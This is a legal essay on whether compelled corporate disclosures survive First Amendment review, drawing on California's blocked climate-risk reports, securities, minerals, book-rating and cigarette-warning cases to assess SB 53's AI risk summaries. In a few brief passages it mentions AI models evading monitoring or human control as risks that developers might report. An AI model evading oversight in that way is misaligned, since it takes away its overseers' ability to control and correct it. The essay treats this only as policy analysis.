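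Lawyers who advise companies on privacy take the broad reading seriously. Privacy World's *The Future of the CA Age Appropriate Design Code Act* (2026), a law-firm blog post, connects the 2024 ruling with all duties to report privacy assessments or publish risks of harm. The Institute for Law, Innovation & Technology had feared the same consequence when it warned against the ruling.

The two readings differ most over a statement that gives an opinion about harm but has nothing to do with other people's speech:

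| Required statement | Opinion about harm? | About other people's speech? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design Code impact assessment | Yes | Mostly | Blocked |
| AB 587 content reports | Implicitly, through definitions | Yes | Blocked |
| Counts of privacy requests | No | No | Not challenged, and contrasted favorably with the Design Code |
| Assessment limited to prolonged use and sensitive data | Partly | No | Left open |
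| A network's own moderation policy, in its own terms | Not necessarily | Yes | Valid, according to the Second Circuit |
| SB 53 risk summaries | Yes | Mostly no | Undecided |

Neither of the 2024 cases involved the kind of statement that SB 53 requires, so a judge could adopt either reading without contradicting what the panel decided. The narrow reading is more faithful to *NetChoice*, because Smith identified the problem in that opinion. *X Corp.* is less clear, since its distinction between a policy and an opinion about that policy could apply to almost any subject. The Ninth Circuit has since drawn on these cases to block California's climate-risk reports, which have nothing to do with online posts, so the narrow reading is harder to defend in that court.

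Even the narrow reading wouldn't protect every requirement to publish an AI safety report. A developer that decides its chatbot shouldn't explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen is judging some information too harmful to provide. It could compare this to a platform's decision to remove a post, and argue that a published threshold for biological risk reveals an editorial judgment.

California can rebut the comparison with editing fairly well by citing SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The Design Code could have reached news reports and teenagers' diaries, but SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks and excludes those from information that is already public. Reporting that a model could carry out a cyberattack or evade human control is even less like editing, because the danger comes from what the model does rather than from what people read.

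## Why was California's climate-risk report blocked while emissions figures were allowed?

The Ninth Circuit's 2024 rulings left open how the court would treat a company's opinion about a danger unrelated to other people's speech. On November 9, 2026, the court ruled on an opinion of that kind in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge to two California climate laws. A three-judge panel let the state require companies to report the greenhouse gases from their own operations. It blocked the state from requiring them to report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or how climate change could hurt their finances. The report on financial risk is the closest thing to an AI risk summary that a federal appeals court has considered.

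### What the two laws required

Governor Newsom signed both laws on October 7, 2023, making California the first state to require such disclosures, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). SB 253 applies to companies that do business in California and have annual revenue above $1 billion. The court's opinion puts their number at about 1,971. Each must report its emissions every year in three groups, which Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) defines:

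- Scope 1 emissions come from sources that the company owns or directly controls.
- Scope 2 emissions come from producing the electricity, steam, heating or cooling that the company buys.
- Scope 3 emissions are the remaining indirect ones, from sources that belong to others, both upstream and downstream of the company.

For a supermarket chain, Scope 1 includes emissions from the diesel its own trucks burn, and Scope 2 includes emissions from the gas a power station burns to light its stores. Scope 3 includes methane from the cows that supply its milk. The first Scope 1 and 2 reports were due on November 10, 2026, the day after the ruling. Scope 3 reports were to begin in 2027.

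SB 261 applies to about 2,675 companies with revenue above $500 million. Each would have to publish a report every two years on its climate-related financial risk and the measures it has adopted to reduce and adapt to that risk. The statute defines the risk as a "material risk of harm" to a company's finances, immediate or long-term. The harm can come from physical risks, such as fires and floods, or from transition risks, which arise from society's response to climate change, such as new laws or changing tastes.

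The supermarket chain would therefore have to consider whether drought will make vegetables more expensive and whether a future legislature will tax its fuel. It would organize the report around a 2017 framework from the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, an international group drawn from finance and industry. The framework covers, among other things, how a company's strategy would hold up in different climate scenarios. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that represented the challengers, puts the maximum penalty for not complying at $50,000 a year.

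### Why the trial judge let both laws stand

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the American Farm Bureau Federation and several California business groups sued in 2024. They argued that the laws compelled speech, conflicted with the federal Clean Air Act and burdened interstate commerce. Judge Otis Wright in Los Angeles dismissed the claims that the laws conflicted with federal law and regulated beyond California's borders. On August 13, 2025, he denied a preliminary injunction on the speech claim.

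Wright thought both laws regulated commercial speech, so he didn't apply strict scrutiny to either. According to FBT Gibbons' *Ninth Circuit Pauses SB 261 Climate Risk Reporting*, he found the emissions figures "purely factual and uncontroversial", the wording of Zauderer review, and held that the more narrative risk reports would probably survive intermediate scrutiny. The distinction he drew between figures and narrative didn't change the outcome.

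With the first climate-risk reports due on January 1, 2026, the challengers filed an emergency motion arguing that the laws would make companies "speak the State's preferred views on climate change", as quoted in the Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez*. They also applied to the Supreme Court, but withdrew that application after the Ninth Circuit (2025) paused SB 261 but not SB 253 on November 18, 2025, in a two-sentence order that gave no reasons. The motion had asked the court to protect only members of the groups that sued, as Farella Braun + Martel's *Ninth Circuit Grants Motion To Enjoin Enforcement of SB 261 Pending Appeal* points out, so a company outside those groups couldn't assume the order covered it.

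On appeal, the Chamber argued that investors' "curiosity" couldn't justify compelled speech, much as the Second Circuit had said of milk drinkers' curiosity in *Amestoy*. It also argued that nobody had shown the laws would meaningfully reduce emissions and that the record contained no proof of widespread corporate deception, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* (2025). At the hearing on January 9, 2026, the judges spent less time on climate policy than on the difference between standardized data and what FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* (2026) calls "judgment-driven narrative".

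### A company's own emissions

Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the majority, held that Scope 1 and 2 figures were commercial speech because they were facts about the company's own operations and because they "bear on capital transactions", such as buying shares (quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed*, 2026). She compared them to "product warnings in capital markets", because high emissions may mean a greater risk of poor returns.

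This defines commercial speech more broadly than the court's ruling on Oregon's drug-price reports did. Those reports described a particular drug that someone might buy, whereas here the product is, in effect, the company itself. Nguyen said the court's recent strict-scrutiny cases didn't apply because SB 253 didn't make any company "attribute culpability", treat its emissions as a moral matter or endorse California's climate policy.

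The majority applied intermediate scrutiny to the emissions figures without deciding whether they qualified for *Zauderer* review, so the appeals court did not endorse Wright's finding that they were uncontroversial. A state defending a law that requires AI companies to disclose test scores can cite *Sanchez* to show that a requirement to disclose figures on a political subject may survive scrutiny, but not that such figures are "uncontroversial".

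California offered three interests to justify the disclosures. The majority accepted two as substantial: giving investors accurate data that companies would otherwise keep to themselves, and reducing emissions. It rejected the third, preventing misleading speech. The state had argued that some companies misled consumers by advertising themselves as environmentally responsible or publicizing their climate commitments. The judges found no evidence that companies routinely misled anyone when they talked about climate change. They also thought that some of the conduct the state cited, such as lobbying against climate bills while using green branding, wasn't inherently misleading. A state that wants to justify AI reports as a check on exaggerated safety claims will therefore probably need evidence that companies exaggerate.

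The state had better evidence for the second interest. The court credited studies showing that emissions fell by roughly 7% to 8% when companies had to report Scopes 1 and 2. This is unusually concrete evidence that a rule directly advances the government's interest, as the Central Hudson test requires. The Chamber had argued that no evidence connected the laws to lower emissions, but the majority disagreed with respect to Scopes 1 and 2.

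The Chamber also argued that California could have passed a narrower law by limiting the duty to public companies or estimating the emissions itself. The majority rejected both arguments.

### Emissions from suppliers and customers

Scope 3 figures are also quantities of gas and would look the same as the other emissions figures in a report. But the majority held that they concerned "diffuse third-party conduct" and had too little connection to the company's own operations and capital transactions to be commercial speech, so they faced strict scrutiny.

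The Scope 3 rule failed even assuming that the state's interests were compelling. Other businesses hold the data, so a company would have to collect figures from its suppliers and contractors or rely on estimates such as industry averages. The court thought neither method accurate enough to justify the requirement when the state had milder options, such as voluntary reporting or making its own estimates. It also thought the connection between these emissions and an investor's decision "too attenuated". California had no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions, because the studies behind the 7% to 8% figure measured the other two scopes.

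The majority had just declined to strike down the Scope 1 and 2 rules on the ground that the state could estimate emissions itself. Part of the explanation is that a company knows its own fuel use better than an official does, but has no such advantage with its suppliers' fuel use. The rest is the choice of test, because an alternative that a court dismisses as merely conceivable under intermediate scrutiny can defeat a law under strict scrutiny.

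SB 253 required emissions figures from oil producers and software companies alike, but the argument about investors is less convincing for some industries than for others. An oil producer's customers burn nearly everything it sells, and a lender would have good reason to ask what happens to the business if they stop. Emissions two or three steps along a software company's supply chain probably do have little bearing on its future profits.

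### The risk report

All three judges agreed that SB 261 was likely unconstitutional, and the court blocked the whole law. Nguyen treated the climate-risk report as a different kind of speech from a record of past emissions. According to Morrison Foerster, she found that the report required companies to predict uncertain future conditions, including possible legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to make normative judgments about how climate change should influence their business models and planning. In her words, the law made companies answer "a speculative and contested policy question" and disclose "subjective ideological assessments".

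The report therefore wasn't commercial speech, and requiring it failed strict scrutiny. California could have informed investors by encouraging companies to disclose voluntarily. It could also have publicized existing disclosures, according to *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026). It could have reduced emissions by regulating them directly, and it hadn't shown that risk reports would reduce them at all.

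"Ideological" is a strong word for a company's report about its own finances. SB 261 didn't require anyone to support a carbon tax, and a supermarket that predicts one may strongly oppose it. Companies routinely forecast interest rates and lawsuits without anyone calling the forecasts ideological. The majority makes a better point about requiring companies to say what they should do. A company that tells the public how climate change ought to alter its strategy has to take some position on how seriously to treat the problem, and the state had chosen both the problem and the format for discussing it.

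This holding is also in some tension with the one on Scopes 1 and 2. Nguyen allowed the emissions figures because they help investors judge the risk of poor returns. SB 261 required companies to report that risk directly, so its disclosures were, if anything, more relevant to an investment. The two holdings are consistent only if a required statement must be factual as well as relevant to a transaction. Under *Sanchez*, the state may require a company to report figures from which investors infer a risk, but may not require the company to infer the risk itself.

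The ruling on Oregon's drug-price law had seemed more permissive toward required disclosures, since a drug maker that lists the factors behind a price increase is also interpreting its own affairs. One possible distinction is that the drug maker explains a decision it has already made about a product on sale, whereas SB 261 asked companies to speculate about what other people will do. If that distinction explains the rulings, an AI risk summary is hard to classify, because it concerns a particular product but estimates what might happen in the future.

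SB 261 reports would have contained some ordinary facts, such as the measures a company had already taken, but these were blocked along with the rest of the report. If a legislature requires records and forecasts in one document, a court may block both, which is a reason to make them separate requirements.

### Judge Bennett's vote and the next steps

Judge Mark Bennett would have blocked both laws, including the Scope 1 and 2 emissions reports. According to WilmerHale, he concurred in the judgment in part and dissented in part. Concurring only in the judgment means accepting the result but not necessarily the reasons, so the distinction between factual and value-laden disclosures may have had the full support of only two judges. One of them, Kiyo Matsumoto, is a visiting trial judge from Brooklyn who couldn't take part if the Ninth Circuit reheard the case en banc. The state's win on emissions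 figures therefore looks more vulnerable than its loss on the risk report, where no judge on the panel sided with the state.

Both sides welcomed parts of the decision. Stempel reported that Daryl Joseffer, head of the Chamber's litigation arm, called it an "important victory" over the "most onerous" requirements and said the Chamber would seek permanent injunctions. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office, the Environmental Defense Fund and Ceres defended the laws. Ceres, a nonprofit that works with investors and companies on sustainability, had filed a brief for the state.

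The panel ruled only on who is likely to win, and the case now returns to Wright. He has to decide whether the Scope 3 requirement can be severed from the rest of SB 253. If it can't, the Scope 1 and 2 requirements could be struck down too, although companies have just had to report under them.

Petitions for rehearing were due around November 23. The Dispute Index's timeline, updated that day, ended with the ruling, and neither it nor the Climate Litigation Database listed a petition or any proceedings before Wright. A party could still petition the Supreme Court.

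### How an AI risk assessment compares

A company challenging SB 53 would present its risk summaries as SB 261 with a different disaster. The comparison is close enough to worry the state, but it doesn't run the same way on every point:

| Point of comparison | SB 261 climate-risk report | SB 53 risk summary | Which law looks stronger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct it describes | Mostly outside forces acting on the company | The company's own model, plus strangers who might misuse it | SB 53, except on misuse |
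| How far it is prediction | Weather, future laws, lawsuits and reputation | Test results, plus an estimate of a disaster with little precedent | Neither clearly |
| Who sets the framework | An outside body, whose framework the state adopted | The developer, on topics the state chose | SB 53 |
| How political the subject is | Very, and for decades | Less so, and more recently | SB 53, for now |
| Who reads it | Investors | The public, including some customers | SB 261 on investing, SB 53 on products |

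#### Whose conduct the company describes

An AI developer trained its model, chose the safeguards and ran the tests, so it knows the model far better than any company can know what laws will pass in the next decade. A finding that the model evaded monitoring during a test is about as close as AI reporting gets to Scope 1 emissions reporting, since the developer owns the system and observed what it did.

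Required disclosure of misuse risk is harder for the state to defend. If someone uses a model to make a weapon, the developer's product contributed, but a third party made the weapon. A challenger would compare this to Scope 3 emissions, such as those from the gas an oil company's customers burn. California could answer that Scope 3 failed partly because reporting companies don't have the data, while an AI developer often has the only data. That is true of data on what the model can do, but much less true of data on how many people want to build such a weapon and what laboratory skills they have. Estimating the risk requires that data too.

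#### How much of it is prediction

SB 261 required companies to make predictions that were partly political, because they had to guess what lawmakers, judges and the public would do about climate change. An AI developer mostly predicts how its models will behave and how criminals might use them. It can also support its predictions with experiments that another laboratory could repeat if it had access to the model.

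But some climate predictions rest on decades of data. A supermarket can use insurers' records of wildfire and flood losses to estimate how often it will lose a warehouse. Nobody has comparable records of AI models contributing to mass casualties. A judge who thought climate forecasts "speculative" might well find the AI estimate worse, particularly since the court also rejected Scope 3 figures as inaccurate.

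SB 53 also requires a normative judgment, because a developer's framework has to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and choosing a threshold means deciding how much danger is too much. A large developer could argue that this is as value-laden as deciding how climate change should affect its strategy. The state would reply that the threshold applies to the developer's own product.

#### Who sets the framework

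California's best argument is probably that SB 53 lets each developer write its own framework and choose its own methods. SB 261 pointed companies to an existing framework with its own list of recommended disclosures, and the majority objected to value judgments made within a framework the state had prescribed.

The difference between the two laws is smaller than it sounds. The climate framework didn't dictate conclusions either, and a company with honest grounds could presumably have reported that its risks were small. SB 53, for its part, lists ten matters that a developer's framework must address and defines catastrophic risk. In *X Corp.*, six categories chosen by the state were enough to raise a First Amendment problem.

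#### How political the subject is

Climate change has divided the American parties for much longer than AI risk has. If a subject must be sufficiently "politically fraught" before judgments about it receive strict scrutiny, SB 53 has a reasonable chance of avoiding that scrutiny, though an election or an accident could change this.

*Sanchez* also gives the state some protection if AI risk becomes a thoroughly partisan issue. Scope 1 and 2 figures concern climate change as much as the risk report does, but the requirement to disclose them survived because they are factual. The politics of the subject counted against the state only when the company had to express a judgment. A requirement to publish scores on a biology test could therefore survive even if a requirement to interpret them did not.

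#### Whether the reader is buying or investing

SB 53 is harder to defend as a law that informs investors than SB 261, the law the court blocked. SB 261 was about financial risk by definition, and its reports were for people deciding where to invest. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage, regardless of the effect on the developer's profits. Investors would care about a disaster that could bankrupt the developer, but if a report on a company's own finances wasn't close enough to a capital transaction, a report on other people's safety seems unlikely to be.

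The state would do better to argue that SB 53 is about a product. Developers publish their risk summaries when they release a particular model, usually to paying customers. Drug makers in Oregon similarly file reports on particular drugs. A business choosing a model to run its software could reasonably want to know whether that model tends to evade control. SB 261 did not tie its climate-risk reports to any product, and Gibson Dunn complained that it applied even to companies that sold nothing in California.

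The product argument is weaker when the danger is mainly to people other than the buyer. Someone who subscribes to a chatbot to draft emails learns little about the purchase from being told the chance that a stranger will use the same chatbot to plan an attack. A warning label usually protects the person who reads it, but most of the potential victims of such an attack aren't customers. The court accepted lower emissions, a benefit to the wider public, as a good reason to require Scope 1 and 2 figures, but only after it had classified those figures as commercial speech on other grounds.

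#### Evidence and alternatives

Even if SB 53's summaries counted as commercial speech, California would still lack studies like those on emissions. Thousands of companies produce emissions every day, so researchers can compare companies that report them with companies that don't. AI catastrophes are too rare for such a comparison, and SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. The state would have to rely mainly on its interest in informing people, which the Ninth Circuit accepted for both drug prices and emissions.

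Under strict scrutiny, the alternatives in *Sanchez* would apply easily to AI. California could publicize the safety reports that developers already release, reward them for releasing more, or run its own tests. It could also regulate the danger directly, as the court suggested it do with emissions. Legislators chose reporting for SB 53 because it seemed less burdensome than the safety duties in SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, but a duty to make a model safe may raise fewer First Amendment problems than a duty to say how dangerous it is.

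California could reply that it knows how to limit emissions from a factory and doesn't yet know what safety standard to set for a frontier model, so it needs the companies' assessments before it can regulate well. A judge might accept that and still ask why the assessments have to be public, when officials could learn just as much by reading them privately.

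## Is a company's risk assessment a fact or an opinion?

In the climate case, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to disclose figures from which investors could infer a risk, but not to state the inference itself. That distinction is harder to apply when a company has already drawn the inference and recorded it. "The model is dangerous" is a judgment, but "Our safety team concluded on March 3 that the model is dangerous" reports an event that anyone with access to the file could check.

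If a state can describe its law as asking only for reports of that kind, it may meet Zauderer review's first condition, that the required statement be purely factual, however speculative the team's conclusion is. The argument has three steps:

1. Once a company has reached a conclusion about risk, it is a fact about the company that it did so.
2. A company can report that fact without endorsing the conclusion, and can add that it disagrees.
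3. A duty to report a fact without endorsing anything is purely factual.

Each of the three steps sounds nearly obvious, and judges have accepted versions of them all. But judges have also struck down laws to which the argument seems to apply.

### A company's reasons for buying its own shares

The ruling most favorable to the state concerns stock buybacks. A company may buy its own shares because it thinks the market undervalues them, which is good news for investors, or because it wants to hit an accounting target or increase executives' pay. In May 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule requiring companies to disclose why they bought back shares. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and two Texas business groups sued, arguing that a company's subjective opinion about the benefits of its own decision could never be purely factual.

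In *Chamber of Commerce of the United States v. SEC* (2023), Judge Jerry Smith, who is not the Judge Smith who wrote the Ninth Circuit's social media opinions, rejected that argument for the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. His court had recently upheld a Texas law requiring platforms to explain why they removed a user's post. He reasoned that if those explanations were purely factual, so was a company's explanation for buying back its shares. He found the buyback explanation uncontroversial too, because the court had already said the same of explanations for content moderation, and he could hardly think of a more controversial topic. He considered the burden light because each company would supply a "privately crafted explanation" in a securities filing and could otherwise say what it liked.

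Like a company buying back shares, an AI developer has reasons for releasing a model, whether or not a state asks for them. But those reasons are different from an estimate of what will happen as a result, and a developer can release a model without ever estimating the chance of a disaster. The buyback ruling therefore gives more support to a law that requires developers to explain why they released a model than to one that requires them to say how likely it is to kill people.

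The ruling is also a shaky precedent. Smith said little about why reasons are facts, because he thought the Texas decision bound him, and nobody disputed that the disclosures were commercial speech. In 2024 the Supreme Court vacated the Texas decision in *Moody v. NetChoice*, but not because it considered such explanations opinions. Smith's panel threw out the buyback rule itself in December 2023, after finding that the SEC had ignored workable suggestions for measuring the rule's effects.

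### The facts inside an opinion

Higher authority for the idea that holding a view is a fact about the person who holds it comes from the Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), a case about misleading investors. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, said in a document it used to sell shares that it believed its contracts were legal. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued Omnicare.

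Justice Elena Kagan, joined by six other justices, held that a sincere statement of pure opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact even if the belief proves wrong, as Proskauer's *Supreme Court Clarifies Liability for Statements of Opinion in Registration Statements* explains. She also explained how an opinion can convey facts:

- Every opinion affirms that the speaker holds it. An executive who writes "we believe our contracts are legal" while thinking the opposite has stated a falsehood.
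- Some opinions contain a separate factual claim. "I believe our televisions are the sharpest available because we use a patented technology" asserts that the company uses one.
- An opinion can imply something about the inquiry behind it. Investors would expect a company that vouches for its contracts to have consulted a lawyer, so the statement may mislead them if it never did.

The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015) explains that, under the Court's rule, a sincere opinion can still create liability if the company leaves out facts about its inquiry or knowledge that conflict with what a reasonable investor would understand from the statement. According to the legal archive Oyez, Justice Antonin Scalia took the narrower view that a pure opinion implies only that the speaker believes it and considers its basis sufficient.

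A defender of AI disclosure laws could use Kagan's point about sincerity to support the first step. A safety team's statement that a model is dangerous is true or false as a report of what the team believes, even if nobody can yet tell whether the team is right.

But the fact that a stated opinion reveals what the speaker believes does not mean the government may compel it. The schoolchildren in *Barnette* objected to affirming a belief. If the school had instead ordered each child to state truthfully whether he or she was loyal to the flag, every answer would have been an accurate fact about a child, and the order would still have intruded on conscience. *Omnicare* dealt with a company that had chosen to give investors its opinion, so the justices had no reason to ask whether the government could have demanded one.

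Kagan's discussion of the basis for an opinion might be more useful to a legislature. A state could require a company to disclose records of who carried out a risk assessment, which tests they ran, how long they took and whether anyone dissented, without requiring it to disclose its conclusion. Readers could learn a good deal from those records.

*Omnicare* also gives some support to the second step, that reporting a conclusion doesn't mean endorsing it. The Court assumed that reasonable investors know that opinions can rest on "a weighing of competing facts" (quoted in Mondaq's *Context, Reasons, Hedges, and Disclaimers*). A reader who sees that a statement is the safety team's opinion should likewise understand that others at the company may weigh the evidence differently.

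### Products "not found" to be conflict free

The hardest case for the second step concerns a 2010 law on minerals from the region around the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), where armed groups raised money from the trade in gold, tin, tantalum and tungsten. Congress required companies that used those minerals from the region to investigate their sources. A company that couldn't establish that a product was free of minerals that financed the armed groups had to report to the SEC and on its website that the product had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'".

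Read literally, that statement truthfully reports the result of the company's own inquiry. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), the D.C. Circuit still rejected the requirement to make it, by two votes to one. The opinions of Judges Randolph and Srinivasan set out the two sides of the argument about endorsement unusually clearly.

Raymond Randolph, writing for the majority, reasoned that minerals don't fight wars, so "not conflict free" is a metaphor that assigns moral responsibility for a war. A company might condemn the atrocities in the strongest terms and deny any responsibility for them, yet the law made it "confess blood on its hands". Congress had given "DRC conflict free" a technical definition, but Randolph didn't think a definition could make the requirement constitutional. If it could, a government could write its own definitions of "fair trade" and "environmentally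 sustainable", then make companies announce that their goods were neither.

Sri Srinivasan, dissenting, pointed out that the manufacturers objected only to the shorthand for the statutory definition. They hadn't challenged the duty to investigate or to list the products, and presumably wouldn't have minded quoting the definition in full. Each company was also free to add an explanation, including that federal law required it to use the phrase. The label could attract unwelcome attention, but so could disclosing a high calorie count.

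In *DC Circuit panel doubles down on invalidating conflict minerals disclosure* (2015), law professor Rebecca Tushnet thought the majority was really expressing disagreement with the full court's 2014 meat-label ruling. She found the majority's treatment of legislative fact-finding "very troubling" because it seemed to forbid a legislature from finding facts on any controversial subject.

Srinivasan's point about adding an explanation is persuasive on the risk of misunderstanding, but less so on the pressure to explain. In the 1986 case over a utility's billing envelopes, the Supreme Court's lead opinion treated pressure to respond to someone else's message as part of the injury. If an AI developer publishes its safety team's alarming conclusion and adds that management disagrees, it can avoid endorsing the conclusion only by making an internal disagreement public.

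Randolph also warned that it is easy to turn an opinion into an assertion of fact by deleting the words "in my opinion". The argument from existing conclusions depends on a similar change in wording. It presents an opinion about danger as a fact by adding "our team concluded that", but the claim about danger stays the same.

However, his ruling struck down only the requirement that companies use the prescribed description, and many kept reporting their findings in different words. A court that followed it could let a state make AI developers investigate and publish their findings, but bar the state from dictating the words they use to describe them.

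SB 53 doesn't prescribe a sentence like the one about minerals, but it defines the "catastrophic risk" that large developers must assess. The appellate lawyer Allon Kedem made a related point about California's social media laws in *AI and the First Amendment*, a podcast from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. He argued that making companies express a policy in the government's terms itself changed their message.

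### Booksellers with no rating to report

The first step assumes that the company has already reached a conclusion. A 2023 Texas law shows what can go wrong when it hasn't. Anyone who wanted to sell library books to public schools had to rate them "sexually explicit" or "sexually relevant", or give them no rating. The duty also covered books already sold that schools still used.

To decide whether a book was explicit, a bookseller had to weigh how graphic it was, how much of it dealt with sex, and whether a reasonable person would think it was intended to titillate or shock. The bookseller then had to decide whether the book offended current community standards of decency. The Texas Education Agency could then issue a "corrected" rating. A bookseller that didn't adopt the correction within 60 days couldn't sell to schools.

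Texas compared the book ratings to nutrition labels and called the work of producing them ministerial, meaning that it required no judgment. In *Book People, Incorporated v. Wong*, Judge Don Willett (2024) disagreed, writing for the Fifth Circuit that weighing many factors in light of a community's standards is "anything but the mere disclosure of factual information". The ratings were also already controversial, after a state representative testified that the law might keep a Pulitzer Prize-winning novel out of schools.

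The power to correct ratings weakened Texas's position further. The state had told the trial judge that it would post the ratings under each bookseller's name, so the public would take a corrected rating as the bookseller's own view even if the bookseller had reached the opposite conclusion. Under *Omnicare*, every statement of opinion conveys at least one fact, that the speaker holds the opinion, and in that case even this fact would be false.

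In *Forcing Businesses to Rate Their Own Speech* (American Enterprise Institute, 2024), Clay Calvert uses the law as an example of legislators giving too little thought to the First Amendment. But when the Fifth Circuit declined to rehear the case, a dissenting opinion argued that the law "doesn't compel anyone to say anything", because it applied only to vendors that wanted to sell to public schools. That argument is stronger when the state is the customer than when it regulates everyone who does business in the state.

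The same court had accepted the buyback rule less than three months before it rejected the book ratings. The two decisions are fairly easy to reconcile. A company that had bought back its shares already had a reason for doing so and could state it in its own words. A bookseller had to form an opinion it had never wanted to form, by reading each book, applying factors the state had chosen and picking one of the state's labels.

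SB 53 falls somewhere between the two, depending on the developer. A company whose safety staff have always written risk assessments before a release already has a conclusion, stated in its own terms. A company whose managers consider catastrophic AI risk science fiction has no such conclusion until the law makes it assess the risk. For that company, the duty looks more like the book ratings, except that the state can't replace the company's conclusion with a corrected one.

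The Ninth Circuit has shown some interest in whether a law makes companies form new opinions or only disclose existing ones. In *NetChoice*, it objected to the forced "creation" of opinions as well as their disclosure. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the *X Corp.* panel suggested a law could require companies to disclose their "existing" content-moderation policies. Paul Mezzina, another lawyer on the a16z podcast, was more suspicious of required reports in general. He grouped together the California laws on child safety, drug prices and climate risk, and said challengers see them as forcing companies to give opinions on controversial subjects.

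A state might try to avoid the problem by first requiring a company to test its model, which regulates the company's conduct, and then requiring it to publish the results. This works well for a test that produces a score, much as a car maker can report the measurements from a crash test. It works less well for a written risk assessment, because the "conduct" is forming an opinion and writing it down.

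### When a conclusion about danger counts as a fact

A state can also defend a statement about danger as fact without attributing it to anyone. "Smoking causes bladder cancer" is a conclusion scientists reached by weighing evidence, yet judges are willing to treat it as a fact.

In 2020 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted eleven new cigarette warnings, each with a sentence and a realistic picture of the harm. The warnings had to cover the top half of the front and back of every pack. R.J. Reynolds and other tobacco companies sued. A trial judge in Texas held that the pictures couldn't be purely factual because viewers would interpret them differently. Someone who saw the heart disease warning, for example, might conclude that open-heart surgery is the usual or best treatment. He also found the images provocative.

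The Fifth Circuit reversed. In *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration*, Jerry Smith (2024) held for a unanimous panel that the warnings were both factual and uncontroversial. He quoted an earlier decision in which the Sixth Circuit said that facts can upset people and cause controversy, but that this "does not magically turn such facts into opinions". The panel also held that images can be factual, according to *No, Big Tobacco* (2024), a post on the legal blog 600 Camp.

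Public Citizen, a consumer group, had argued in a brief that the pictures, like the text, gave consumers factual information about the risks of smoking. The companies saw them as propaganda, and R.J. Reynolds' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2024) called the warnings "massive, provocative, and misleading" and argued that the ruling conflicted with decisions of the D.C. and Ninth Circuits. The D.C. Circuit had rejected an earlier set of pictures in 2012, partly because the government had chosen them mainly to provoke emotion.

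The full Fifth Circuit refused to rehear the case in May 2024, according to *Tobacco Industry Loses Another Legal Challenge to Graphic Cigarette Warnings* (Richardson, 2024), and the Supreme Court declined to take it that November. Tushnet (2024), in *5th Circuit allows image-based tobacco warnings*, wrote that even in 2022 she would have expected the tobacco companies to win. She attributed the change to a sudden shift in the politics of commercial speech, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on any one ruling in this area.

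The Fifth Circuit's ruling on cigarette warnings gives the most support to laws that require AI companies to disclose alarming measurements. Under the court's reasoning, a finding that a model helped novices plan an attack is still factual, even if it alarms everyone who reads it. The ruling gives much less support to requiring disclosure of an uncertain estimate of catastrophic risk, because the FDA's warnings rested on decades of research, including a 2014 Surgeon General's report that newly attributed eleven diseases to smoking.

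Later evidence can also contradict what the government has treated as fact. In his conflict-minerals opinion, Randolph gave the example of an egg industry group. The Federal Trade Commission had ordered the group to stop advertising that eggs don't raise people's cholesterol, and a court upheld the order. In 2015 a federal advisory committee found no appreciable relationship between the cholesterol people eat and the cholesterol in their blood.

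A dated report of somebody's conclusion is safer in this respect. "Our team concluded in March that the risk was low" will still be true if scientists decide in June that the risk was high. William Jay, the third lawyer on the a16z podcast, pointed out that a standard government warning has a different advantage, because everyone can tell whose message it is. He thought challenges to such warnings were likely to be the weakest. But a state that writes the statement itself has to be able to show that it is true. The state can avoid having to prove anything about the danger by having the company write the statement, but then it is demanding the company's own opinion.

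### Five statements about one model

Suppose an imaginary developer, Larkfield, is about to release a model that it has tested for help with dangerous laboratory work. A state could try to make it publish any of the following:

1. **A test score:** "The model completed 31 of the 50 tasks in our laboratory-planning test."
2. **A threshold result:** "That is above the limit of 25 tasks in our own safety framework."
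3. **The safety team's written conclusion:** "With its safeguards, the model poses a low but real risk of helping a novice cause mass casualties."
4. **A new estimate:** "There is a 1 in 4,000 chance that the model will contribute to mass casualties within two years." Larkfield had never calculated such a number before the state asked for it.
5. **A personal belief:** "Our chief executive thinks advanced AI will probably do humanity more harm than good."

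The state doesn't need the argument from existing conclusions for the test score, because the score is a fact about the model. Larkfield could object that somebody had to choose the fifty tasks, but the nutrition figures on a cereal box also depend on a serving size that somebody chose. The state could still lose this advantage by attaching a verdict to the number. If it required every model that scored above 25 to carry the words "not found to be safe", Randolph's objection to the minerals label would apply.

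Reporting the threshold result takes only arithmetic if Larkfield set a numerical limit for its own purposes, much like reporting that it missed a sales target. If the law made Larkfield set the limit, as SB 53 does, the state has already compelled a judgment, even though the published result contains none. And if the limit is a phrase such as "meaningful help to a novice", someone has to judge whether the model has exceeded it, so the result is also an opinion.

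The argument from existing conclusions matters most for the safety team's conclusion, which the team wrote in its own words before anyone demanded it. If Larkfield relied on that conclusion in deciding to release the model, the buyback ruling supports the state fairly directly. If the executives overruled the team, the conclusion wasn't the company's reason for doing anything, though it is still a record of what the team thought.

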